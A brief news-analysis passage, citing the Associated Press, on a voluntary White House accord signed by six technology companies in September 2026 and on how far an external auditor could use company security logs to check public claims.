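According to the Associated Press, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could compare a company's security logs with its public claims, so the same logs would serve both internal security and, to a modest extent, outside verification. But the accord is voluntary, so it gives the auditor no legal right to logs that a company withholds.
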